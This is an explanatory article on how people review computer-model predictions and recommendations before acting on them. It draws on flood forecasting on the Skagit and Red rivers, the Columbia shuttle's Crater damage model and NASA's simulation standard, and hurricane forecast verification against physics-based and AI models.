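# Human Review of Model Recommendations Before They Are Used in Decisions

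## What model recommendations are and how people review them

In human review of model recommendations, a person examines what a computer model predicts or proposes before anyone acts on it. Engineers review damage estimates for spacecraft, forecasters review storm tracks, and doctors review scans that software has already read. Caseworkers, lenders, recruiters and military officers review scores and lists. In some of these settings review is a professional habit, while in others a law requires it or regulates a system more lightly when a person reviews the output before it is acted on.

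A model is a simplified representation, built from equations or learned from data, that turns inputs into an estimate about the world. US bank regulators use a similar but narrower definition. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A simulation is a run of a model to see how a situation would unfold under stated conditions. A prediction is a model's estimate of something unknown, such as a probability, a score or the height of a river. A recommendation proposes an action, which a person may accept or reject. The decision is the choice that somebody then makes and is responsible for.

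### From a simulation to an evacuation order

In December 2025, a series of storms hit the Skagit River in Washington State. In one ensemble at CW3E (2025), a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, about 80% of the simulations predicted at least four inches of rain near the Skagit within 24 hours. An ensemble is a set of weather model simulations of the same weather, usually with slightly different starting conditions.

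Rainfall then goes into a river model. The West Gulf River Forecast Center's *River Forecast Timeline* describes the routine at that centre, a sister of the one that covers the Skagit. Staff check the hourly rainfall measurements and add forecast rain in six-hour blocks. The model calculates how much water the soil absorbs and how much runs off, and staff enter the releases that dam operators plan. Forecasters evaluate the resulting curve of river height over time, change it where needed based on local knowledge, and publish it as the official forecast. A local weather office reviews the forecast again before issuing a flood warning, so people have normally reviewed it twice by the time it reaches a county.

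On December 9 the forecast crest at the city of Mount Vernon was 36.91 feet, and Skagit County (2025) encouraged people in low-lying areas to plan for a possible evacuation. By 5 a.m. the next day the forecast had risen to 41.54 feet. The county advised upriver towns to leave and told everyone else on the 100-year floodplain (land with a 1% chance of flooding in any year) to be ready for a notice within 24 hours. When the forecast reached 42.13 feet later that day, the county told all floodplain residents to leave immediately. *Understanding Current and Future Skagit Flood Risk Through New Modeling Capabilities* (2026), by the Skagit Climate Science Consortium together with the Swinomish tribe and the Skagit River System Cooperative, reports that the order covered 75,000 people and that peak flows take about eight hours to travel down from the gauge at Concrete to Mount Vernon.

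Every river height in that sequence is a prediction. County officials, not a model, proposed that people leave. If the county had programmed a rule such as "evacuate when the forecast crest exceeds the top of the flood wall", the software would have produced a recommendation, and the officials would have had to accept or override it. *Strengthening water partnerships* (Chipps, 2026) describes how water managers at the US Army Corps of Engineers also use these forecasts to choose how much water to hold behind dams, and then report their releases to the forecasters, who update the forecast.

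### Why an output needs interpretation

A model's output can mislead for reasons that a person may notice but the software cannot detect. The Red River flood of 1997 provides examples of most of these reasons. The National Weather Service estimated that the flood did about $3.6 billion of damage in and around Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The agency surveyed its own performance afterwards, and its *Forecasting Methodology* gives the crest at East Grand Forks as 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook that forecasters had issued in late February.

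Part of the trouble was that the model left out the five bridges that cross the river within the city. A later hydraulic analysis put their effect at 0.8 foot. Forecasters often rely on a site file for places they have never seen, and the file for East Grand Forks contained almost nothing about the bridges, so a diligent reviewer would have missed them too. The Weather Service has since added the submerged bridges to its flood model, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). Forecasters did notice that the software could not represent the meltwater standing on flat, frozen fields. They compensated by hand, lowering the melt rate at first and raising it once the water began to run.

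The flood also took the model outside its range of validity, the conditions under which people have tested it and can rely on it. To turn a flow of water into a river height, forecasters use a rating curve, which the US Geological Survey draws from measured flows and does not normally extend past them. The 1997 crest stood 5.55 feet above the previous record. The forecasting software filled in the missing stretch of the curve by logarithmic extrapolation. On a river this flat, the same flow can produce quite different heights as the water rises and falls. According to the hydraulic analysis, this effect accounted for 2.0 feet of a 3.8-foot error. The Federal Reserve warns banks that even a sound model with accurate outputs carries high risk if somebody misapplies it.

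A model's inputs can also be missing or uncertain. A blizzard in early April 1997 cut communications, so much of the precipitation data the model needed never arrived. An aircraft survey of the snow filled the gap about a week later, but the software treated the survey's estimates as exact.

Some uncertainty also does not appear in the output. The spring outlook gave two numbers, one assuming no further rain or snow and one assuming a normal amount. It gave no figure for a wet spring, and the model could not estimate its own uncertainty. In mid-April the National Weather Service raised its crest forecast from 50 feet to 54 over four days, in steps of half a foot to a foot, so each new number looked as firm as the one it replaced. Ezio Todini, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), describes a river forecast with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 5. With a levee at 12 metres,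 the mean alone looks safe, but the chance of overtopping is about 34%.

Ensembles help with this, up to a point. In *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026), which tests an AI flood model, the 20 runs agreed with one another more closely than their errors justified, so the resulting probability map was nearly a yes-or-no map. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that reading the share of runs as a real-world probability implicitly assumes the model's structure is perfect. Their example is the UN climate panel, which gave only about a two-in-three chance that the temperature in 2100 would fall within the range to which climate models assigned 90%. By the same reasoning, 80% of runs showing heavy rain near the Skagit is evidence, probably strong evidence, of heavy rain, but it doesn't mean the chance is 80%.

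Suppose, though, that the probability is exactly right. It still does not settle what to do, because that depends on values the model does not contain. The simplest way to see this is the cost-loss rule. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that action would avoid if the event occurs, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting costs *C* whether or not the flood comes. Waiting costs *L* if it comes and nothing if it does not, or *pL* on average. So acting is cheaper on average when

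*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If an evacuation costs 2 million dollars and would avoid a loss of 10 million, the threshold for evacuating is the cost-loss ratio, 20%. At a 15% chance of flooding, the expected avoidable loss is 1.5 million, which is less than the cost of evacuating. At 30% it is 3 million, so evacuating is the better choice. A nursing home that cannot move its residents quickly has more to lose than a warehouse next door, so it should evacuate at a lower probability. Stephenson (2025) derived the expected total loss over many warnings from the cost-loss ratio and the base rate, which is how often the event happens.

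People have to set *C* and *L*, because a river model doesn't produce them. That means putting a figure on a life or a lost week of wages and deciding whose costs count. The rule also describes a single choice, whereas a county can wait for the next forecast, giving up some evacuation time for better information. In *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (2007), Rebecca Morss and Eugene Wahl examine that trade-off at Grand Forks, where the wish for a certain forecast had to be weighed against the risk of missing the event, and it was not obvious who was responsible for using the forecast well.

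### Forms of review

In the strict sense, human review means that a person with the power to change what happens next examines an output before anyone acts on it. Organisations arrange this review differently, and the arrangement determines what the reviewer sees.

Approval before use means that no output is used until a person approves it, as with the river forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common label "in the loop" for this and calls it the strongest and slowest kind of control. It is also the kind that turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many outputs to review, with people approving them without considering whether they are right.

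In an independent second reading, a person judges the case before seeing the model's answer, and someone then compares the two. This requires a full extra assessment. It protects the reviewer from anchoring on the model's answer, but only if the reviewer has the underlying data. In 1997 the forecast centre's products gave river heights but not flows. According to the Weather Service's survey, city engineers and the Army Corps could have checked the conversion themselves with both figures.

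Many organisations cannot review every case, so people review only those the software flags as uncertain or unusually serious. The software decides the rest. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence in a case that seems routine, the case is not flagged and nobody sees the mistake.

In supervision with power to stop, often called "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an operator oversees automatic floodgates. This arrangement works when trouble develops slowly enough for the person to notice and stop it, and much less well when the first wrong action does the damage.

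Review on request happens after the decision, when the affected person asks for it. Strictly speaking, this is a remedy and falls outside the definition above. It can correct individual mistakes, but only for people who learn of the decision and have the time and confidence to contest it.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act attach consequences to human review, so an organisation may have reasons to claim it that have little to do with catching mistakes. Whether the reviewer could change anything is a better guide than the label. The bank guidance has a useful standard called "effective challenge", under which people checking a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change. The standard applies to the scrutiny of models over their whole life, but a reviewer of single outputs who lacks any of these qualities faces much the same difficulty.

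### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people overlook problems because the system did not flag them, and how they act on wrong advice. They may miss the cues that signal an error, or they may believe the machine is more accurate than they are. Unlike rubber-stamping, automation bias can occur even when a reviewer studies a case at length.

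The opposite failure is undue distrust, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using the system, and so lose the benefit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this "algorithm aversion", the name Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave it in 2015. An organisation that worries only about automation bias can easily push its reviewers into algorithm aversion, for instance by treating a high rate of overrides as proof of diligence.

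High agreement rates can also mislead. People who accept everything from an accurate system will do well on average, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count this as appropriate reliance, because they are merely complying. Appropriate reliance requires them to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure how well they leave correct output alone.

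### When review lowers error

Those two abilities are enough to work out whether review makes outcomes more accurate. Let *e* be the share of model outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Uncaught errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The reviewer's own new errors make up (1 − *e*)*w*. So

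final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Take a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, and give that person two different models to check.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model wrong 20% of the time | Model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 20 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 24 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | 144 (14.4%) | 58.5 (5.85%) |

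The same reviewer, working equally well, improves the first model's results and worsens the second's. Review lowers error only when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently when *e* > *w*/(*c* + *w*). For this reviewer, the break-even point is a model error rate of about 7%. An organisation that switches to a better model can therefore make a useful check harmful, even if the check itself stays the same. To lower error when the model's error rate is 5%, the reviewer would need to catch more than 57% of errors or spoil fewer than about 2.1% of correct outputs.

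This is also the best argument for reviewing only flagged cases. Suppose the model that errs 5% of the time flags 100 of its 1,000 outputs, and half of its 50 errors are among them. The error rate among the flagged outputs is then 25%, well above break-even. The reviewer corrects 10 errors there and introduces 2.25, so total errors fall from 50 to about 42, whereas reviewing everything raised them to 58.5.

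A reviewer's *c* and *w* can change. Automation bias lowers *c*, distrust raises *w*, and both values probably shift with workload and with how rare errors are. Experiments that measured them had mixed results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help clearly raised accuracy only where the AI was right.

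The formula also depends on someone being able to tell afterwards which outputs were wrong, which can be hard, as the Skagit flood shows. The river crested at Mount Vernon at a record 37.73 feet and the flood wall held, Northwest News Network's *Live updates* (2025) reported. The crest was more than four feet below the forecast behind the evacuation order. The weather newsletter BalancedWx (2025), in *Evaluating NWS staffing and operational posture at the end of 2025*, first called the forecast a substantial miss. It withdrew the criticism the same day because a radio story by Ryan (2025), *Army Corps of Engineers temporarily takes over Skagit River dams*, included the Corps' preliminary estimate that its dam operations had lowered the peak by 4 to 5 feet.

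That would explain the whole gap if the forecast had made no allowance for the dams. But the Corps had taken control of them on December 8 (Celestine, 2025, *Army Corps Regulates Peak Flow to Mitigate Extensive Flooding in Skagit County*), two days before the highest forecast, so forecasters may already have counted some of the storage. The City of Seattle, which owns one of the dams, attributes the gap to both the stored water and a forecast that did not fully come true. Separating the two takes another simulation, of the kind the U.S. Army describes, in which engineers model the river as if the water had passed straight through the reservoirs.

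Some errors do more harm than others, but the formula counts them all equally. With the better model in the table, review removes 20 errors per thousand cases and adds 28.5. If the errors removed are missed floods and those added are needless evacuations, review is still worth having as long as a missed flood is at least 1.43 times as bad as a needless evacuation, which it surely is. Review also takes time. On a river where the peak takes eight hours to arrive, an hour of review leaves people one hour less to evacuate.

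Other reasons for review have little to do with accuracy. Residents can question a county official about an evacuation order and vote out the people responsible for it, but they can't do either with a river model. The people affected also have a claim to be heard. A household may know that its only road out is already under water, and a refused borrower may know that the unpaid debt on file belongs to someone else. When such facts correct a mistake, they raise *c*. But many people would say that anyone facing a serious decision should get a hearing even if the answer stays the same, and on that view an organisation with a very accurate model still owes them one.

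## The Columbia shuttle's damage model and NASA's rules for simulations

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew members. During launch 16 days earlier, a block of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the impact on film the next day, ran a computer model of the damage over the weekend and reviewed the output. The model predicted a hole deeper than the heat shield's thickness, but the reviewers concluded that the shuttle could land safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs, almost hour by hour, how they reached that conclusion. The case shows that human review can fail as a safeguard, but it does not show that the reviewers should simply have trusted the model, which the investigators found inadequate for the task.

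### What Crater calculated

The orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, had light tiles on its underside, so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a much tougher material, protected the front edges of the wings. The model, called Crater, estimated damage to the tiles. It was a single equation for the depth *p* of the hole that a piece of debris would make:

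*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*₂^(1/6))

Here *L*, *d* and *ρ*₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and *S* and *ρ*₂ are the strength and density of the tile. *V* is the debris's speed straight into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The constant 0.0195 comes from tests. If *V*₀ stays the same, debris twice as long and twice as wide makes a hole twice as deep. Because *V* depends on the angle of impact, foam travelling at 720 feet per second, at 10 degrees to the surface, has a *V* of only 125 feet per second.

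Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids during the Apollo programme, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether ice falling from the tank could cause damage, and nobody had used it during a flight before.

Engineers had calibrated Crater only on pieces of debris no larger than 3 cubic inches, which they fired or dropped at single tiles. They tested nothing bigger because they did not believe anything bigger could hit the orbiter. The largest block they entered in January 2003 measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times that of the largest test piece. Yet the foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within the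 equation's stated limits. Only its diameter was too large, at 6 inches when the maximum was 2. Somebody checking the inputs one by one would have found a single value too high by a factor of three, and could have underestimated how far the foam was outside the tested range.

The coating threshold *V*₀ was a further guess. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the slides for the engineers' briefing, lists test thresholds that fall from 542 feet per second for a 0.11-cubic-inch piece to 208 for a 3-cubic-inch piece. For the 1,920-cubic-inch block, it uses 33 feet per second. No test supports that number, but with it the equation roughly reproduces a half-inch gouge that a similar piece of foam may have left on a 1992 flight. In one example, doubling the threshold cut the predicted depth from 3.37 inches to 2.49.

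The engineers modelled nine combinations of tile and location, and in six of them the predicted hole was clearly deeper than the tile. At one location, where the tiles were at most 2.8 inches thick, the model predicted a gouge 4.7 inches deep and more than two feet long. If the predictions were accurate, hot gas could reach the aluminium airframe during re-entry and burn through it.

### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

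For two reasons, the engineers judged that the foam would stop at the densified layer at the bottom of the tile. Crater had been conservative in the tests, predicting deeper holes than the debris made and sometimes a hole where there was none. It also treated each tile as uniform, although the bottom layer of a real tile is denser and stronger than the rest.

The argument that Crater was conservative rested on tests with debris of up to 3 cubic inches. Crater overestimated the damage in those tests, but they did not show whether the overestimate would grow, shrink or reverse for a piece hundreds of times larger. Parker and colleagues also noted that once foam breaks the coating, small changes in energy can cause significant damage, which makes it risky to rely on a margin.

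The densified layer is a better argument, because the equation leaves out a real layer. This justifies expecting a hole shallower than 4.7 inches, but it doesn't show that the foam would stop at that layer. The Board found that the team had assumed it would, without theoretical or experimental validation.

The next calculation relied on this assumption. To estimate how hot the structure would get, the engineers modelled cases of missing or gouged tiles, each with the densified layer at least partly in place. In one case, with a tile missing from an access panel, an aluminium part reached 790°F. The design limit for the structure was 350°F, but the slides mark the result "No issue" because the team was applying looser criteria from a 1996 study of meteoroid damage, which allowed some structural damage if the orbiter could still land. The finding that there would be no burn-through therefore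 depended on a judgement about how deep the damage would go, but by the time managers heard it, it sounded as if it came entirely from calculation.

### The leading edge

The foam that destroyed Columbia hit the eighth carbon panel on the leading edge of the wing. The engineers had assessed those panels with a different equation from the one they used for the tiles, and nobody established that they were wrong about the tiles.

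That equation resembled Crater and dated from 1984. Its authors had tested it with ice cylinders less than an inch across and under four inches long, because ice then seemed the only realistic threat, and they meant it to help designers choose the thickness of the panels. There was no test of foam on carbon panels at all. Parker and colleagues give these predictions for foam at 720 feet per second, against a panel 0.233 inches thick:

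| Angle of impact | Predicted depth (inches) |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.11 |
| 10° | 0.18 |
| 15° | 0.23 |
| 20° | 0.28 |
| 25° | 0.33 |

The calculation implied that foam would go through the panel at angles much above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path produced 15 possible strikes, including twelve on tiles and one on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam is lighter and softer than ice and concluded that a panel would withstand impacts of up to 21 degrees. That figure did not come from a measurement, and it matched the worst angle among the possible strikes. The slide also lists the foam's own density as an input. If the equation used it, the calculation had already accounted for the foam's lightness, and only its softness remained as a reason to expect less damage. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels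 further.

After the accident, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at 777 feet per second at a panel that had flown 26 times on another shuttle. It struck at about 25 degrees, an angle that included a small allowance for the spin of the original piece, and made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches. An earlier shot at a different panel had left only a 5.5-inch crack, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought would probably not have let in enough hot gas to do serious harm. An equation that uses only speed, size and angle cannot explain such a difference. The 1984 equation's prediction was in the right direction for the panel that mattered, but some of that was probably luck, because the equation was based on ice data, the projectile was foam, and the panels varied so much.

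### How the uncertainty disappeared

The engineers presented their work on the morning of January 24 to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its test data, but their slides were less clear. The slide on test data had a title about "conservatism", and the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was its last line. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information whose critique the Board reprints, suggested that the title should have been about the models' irrelevance. The closing slide did make a safe return conditional on the heat analysis for several missing tiles, which was still unfinished.

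An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the Evaluation Room, summarised all this for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He had about three minutes and showed no charts. He described Crater as the "official evaluation tool" and reported possible tile damage but no sign of a burn-through. He also said there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. These were all inputs to the equation, and he did not mention that the equation itself might be worthless for debris of this size. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would matter only for repairs after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

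Even a fuller report might have changed little. On January 22, two days before the briefing, managers had decided against photographing the wing. By then, engineers had made three requests for pictures, which military cameras could have taken. A contractor's manager told the team that the request would go forward only if the need was "mandatory". The engineers could not show that without evidence of serious damage, and the pictures would have been the best evidence.

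Ham had also told colleagues on January 21 that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. In the cost-loss rule, that belief sets the avoidable loss *L* at zero, so no probability of damage can justify acting. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out how it could have attempted a rescue. Crews working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, and Columbia's supplies would have lasted until February 15. The first step was only to photograph the shuttle, but the plan needed everything to go right, exposed a second crew to the same foam problem, and required managers to know about the damage within the first week. It was still feasible, so the avoidable loss was seven lives.

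### Tool, reasoning and reporting

Believing the model would have helped in January 2003, but always believing a model is a bad rule. Crater gave false alarms even on the small debris it was built for, and the Board found it inadequate for assessing debris damage to the heat shield before launch or in flight. The Board recommended replacing such tools with validated models based on the physics of impacts. More capable impact codes already existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this job because of the time needed to match them to test results.

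A poor tool need not lead to a poor decision, though, if its users recognise when it can't help. The error rate *e* in the earlier formula for review describes how a model performs on cases like those people have checked. Nobody knew *e* for a 1,200-cubic-inch block, so the prediction was not grounds for either alarm or reassurance. The engineers treated it as an overestimate, which is a much stronger claim than calling it unreliable. Their requests for pictures suggest that many of them knew the analysis could not settle the question, but they had to give an answer without the evidence needed to settle it.

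The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and had reservations about using it for Columbia. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody consulted the experienced analysts in California. NASA had predicted in an October 2002 risk assessment that the move would increase the risk to shuttle flights.

The reporting failure also deprived managers of the fact most likely to make them ask questions. The faulty reasoning probably did more harm than the faulty tool, because the same output could have supported a demand for pictures. Even with sound reasoning and honest reporting, engineers would have faced managers who expected them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. If the managers had instead asked for proof that it was safe, Crater could not have provided it.

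### What NASA now requires

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009, 2024) goes back to a 2004 review of what the accident meant for the whole agency. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full one in 2008. The current revision has 43 requirements. Most specify what engineers must record, including a model's permissible uses, its limits, and the conditions under which they have tested it against reality.

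One requirement closely fits the case of Crater. Engineers must either use a model within its permissible uses and tested conditions or attach a warning to the results. In the warning, they must state which limit they exceeded and by how much, and assess the effect on the results. For Columbia, they would have had to warn that the foam was hundreds of times larger than any test piece and that the effect on accuracy was unknown.

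When engineers report results to decision-makers, they must pass on such warnings, along with any violated assumptions, error messages, unresolved defects and waived requirements. They must also give the uncertainty as a number or in words and explain how they estimated it, or state plainly that no estimate exists. The report must include the findings of technical reviews and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. Managers would then have known that the analyst was using Crater for the third time.

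Engineers also rate the model and its results on 11 factors, usually from 0 to 4. Five factors concern the model's development:

- the origin of its data
- verification, which checks that the software does what its designers intended
- validation, which compares its output with the real world
- technical review of the development
- management of the development process

The other six concern a particular use:

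- how well the use fits the model
- the origin of the inputs
- the treatment of uncertainty
- robustness, meaning how well people know which inputs change the answer
- technical review of the use
- management of the process

For every factor, level 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, level 1 means that the model's concept suits the problem. Level 2 means that its results agree with measurements from a representative system. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires it across the real system's whole range of operation, in its actual operating environment. Engineers must meet every condition of a level to claim it. NASA also tells them not to combine the factors into a total, so good documentation cannot make up for missing tests.

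The levels below illustrate how this might work for the tile analysis of January 2003. They are the author's own, and neither NASA nor the Board has scored Crater this way.

| Factor | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1 at most | The largest test piece had 1/400 of the foam's volume |
| Fit of the use | 0 | No evidence supported using the equation at this size |
| Origin of inputs | 1 | Film gave the size and speed, but the coating threshold was a guess |
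| Uncertainty | 1 | Engineers named the main sources but gave no range for the depth |
| Robustness | 2 | They tried different speeds, angles and thresholds |
| Review of the use | 0 or 1 | Colleagues discussed the work, but the experienced Crater analysts did not see it |

Someone else might score a row or two differently, but the fit of the use would be hard to score above 1, since level 2 requires a use within the model's limits. The same equation could plausibly score a 3 or 4 on that factor when used for ice on launch day. This contrast matters because Crater became the official tool through those routine uses.

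The 2024 revision made this contrast clearer by separating a model's capability from the quality of its results in each use. Earlier versions mixed factors from development and use in a single credibility assessment of the results. The revision separated them partly because some teams only build models and others only run them. A team can therefore inherit a good capability assessment, but it still has to assess its own use. The revision also added a required risk assessment and a record of known defects, and it turned several recommendations into requirements, including guidance for users and records of the units of measurement.

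The standard sets no minimum level for any factor. Each programme chooses its own thresholds, and engineers report how far an analysis falls short of them. The standard binds a programme only when an official directive cites it, although NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions. Programmes can also alter its requirements with approval. A low score doesn't show whether the danger is larger or smaller than the model predicts. The most important limit is that the standard governs what managers are told, so they can learn that an analysis rates 0 and still decline to take a photograph.

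### Applying the standard to AI models

NASA (2026) added guidance on AI to the handbook that accompanies the standard. The standard generally applies where an AI model predicts how a real system will behave, or contributes significantly to such a prediction. It is less relevant to chatbots, image generators and note-taking software, except where the accuracy of the notes is critical, such as during validation tests.

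The handbook treats AI models much like other statistical models. Engineers should explain where the training data came from, how they built and trained the model, and how it performs on validation data not used in training. They should also show that they have enough data, that it covers abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, and that they have looked for coincidental patterns. Overly clean data is also a problem, because a model trained on it may fail on noisy real inputs. The advice on abnormal conditions would have been hard to follow for Crater. The engineers left large debris out of their tests because they thought it could not happen, and people with that belief would also leave it out of a training set.

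Engineers increasingly use machine learning to build surrogate models, which imitate a simulation but run much faster. According to NASA, a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the original and adds some of its own. A surrogate trained on Crater's output would contain no more information about large pieces of foam than Crater did, and its users would be one step further from the tests that show Crater's limits. For critical decisions, surrogates built with machine learning are subject to the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model.

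Some AI models cannot meet these demands. Users of many commercial products can inspect neither the model nor its training data. Even "open" models often come with only their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and not the training data. NASA accepts that this may make evaluation difficult or impossible. It also makes it harder to warn that a model is being used outside its valid range, the warning that would have mattered most for Columbia. In 2003 anyone with Crater's documentation could compare the 3 cubic inches of debris used to test it with the 1,920 cubic inches estimated for the foam that hit the shuttle. If a model's training data is secret, an engineer would first have to find the limits of its valid range by experiment.

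## Hurricane forecasters and their computer models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami have a long record of how well they and their models perform, which the engineers who ran Crater lacked for large debris. Every six hours during a storm in the Atlantic or eastern Pacific, a forecaster compares the output of a dozen or more models and issues an official forecast. Within five days, anyone can compare the forecasts with what the storm did and work out whether the forecaster improved on the models. Forecasters used to predict a storm's track about as accurately as the best model guidance, but since 2025 an AI model has been more accurate at most lead times. They still improve somewhat on the models' forecasts of a storm's strength, particularly when it strengthens fast.

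### From model runs to an official forecast

The official forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The forecaster has about three hours to produce it, and results from the largest models take longer than that to arrive. As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues explain in *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (2026), the forecast based on conditions at 12:00 UTC goes out at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main US global model, the GFS, arrives only at about 16:00. The forecaster therefore uses the 06:00 run, which software shifts so that its 12:00 position matches the storm's actual position at that time.

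The GFS and its European counterpart are physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern its motion. Forecasters look at both single runs and ensembles. Simpler statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus aids combine the results of several models. TVCA, a track aid, takes a plain average, while HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects their usual biases.

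In 2025 forecasters also began using AI weather models in operations. These models learn from decades of past weather how pressure, wind and temperature develop together. They apply those patterns to current conditions instead of solving equations. They run much faster than physics-based models, so forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to compare. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett points out that the two kinds of model make different types of error, so it is useful to have both.

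The forecaster weighs all this against satellite images and any aircraft measurements, then explains the result in a short public discussion, so readers can see where and why the forecast departs from the models. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023), for example, the forecaster put the track near a blend of the GFS and European models, slightly faster than the simple consensus. The forecaster also set the wind forecast at the high end of the guidance, partly because a statistical index gave about a 1 in 4 chance of rapid strengthening.

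### Measuring error and skill

After the season, the Center compares each forecast with the "best track", its own reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

An average error means little unless one knows how hard the storms were to forecast. Skill therefore compares it with the error of a simple baseline:

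skill (%) = 100 × (*b* − *f*) ÷ *b*

Here *b* is the baseline's average error and *f* is the forecast's. For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without using data on the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, official 48-hour track forecasts had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles (61 miles), compared with 190.6 nautical miles for CLIPER5. Their skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72%. A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one worse than the baseline would have negative skill.

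The skill of 48-hour intensity forecasts in the Atlantic rose slightly in 2025, from 39.4% to 40.7%, even though the forecasts were less accurate. Their average error was 13.7 knots, 37% more than over the previous five years, but the baseline's error rose by 40%. The storms were harder to forecast, though the baseline is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Cangialosi and colleagues caution against relying on it for a single storm.

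### What forecasters add to track forecasts

A fair comparison uses only the occasions when every model was available, so the official 48-hour error below differs a little from the one above. These are average track errors in the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles:

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 (baseline) | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
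| TVCA (plain average) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| HCCA (corrected consensus) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |

Forecasters did far better than the GFS, but their average error was only about 3 nautical miles smaller than HCCA's at 48 hours and 6 larger at 120 hours. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, they were about as skillful as the leading consensus aids. Forecasters therefore added almost nothing to the average accuracy of a good method for combining the models.

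The DeepMind figures are for its ensemble average, which beat the official forecast up to four days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues call the advantage slight, and it is when measured by skill, which at 48 hours was 78% for DeepMind and 74% for the official forecast. But DeepMind's error was 16% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day error was 22% smaller than the official one. The 2025 track results contradict Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, though the claim was true of the established models in the Atlantic over the three seasons.

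Forecasters were using DeepMind's output in 2025, and at most lead times they would have done better on average to repeat its track forecast unchanged. They could hardly have known this, because the model had no operational record, and it is reasonable to give a new model limited weight until it has one.

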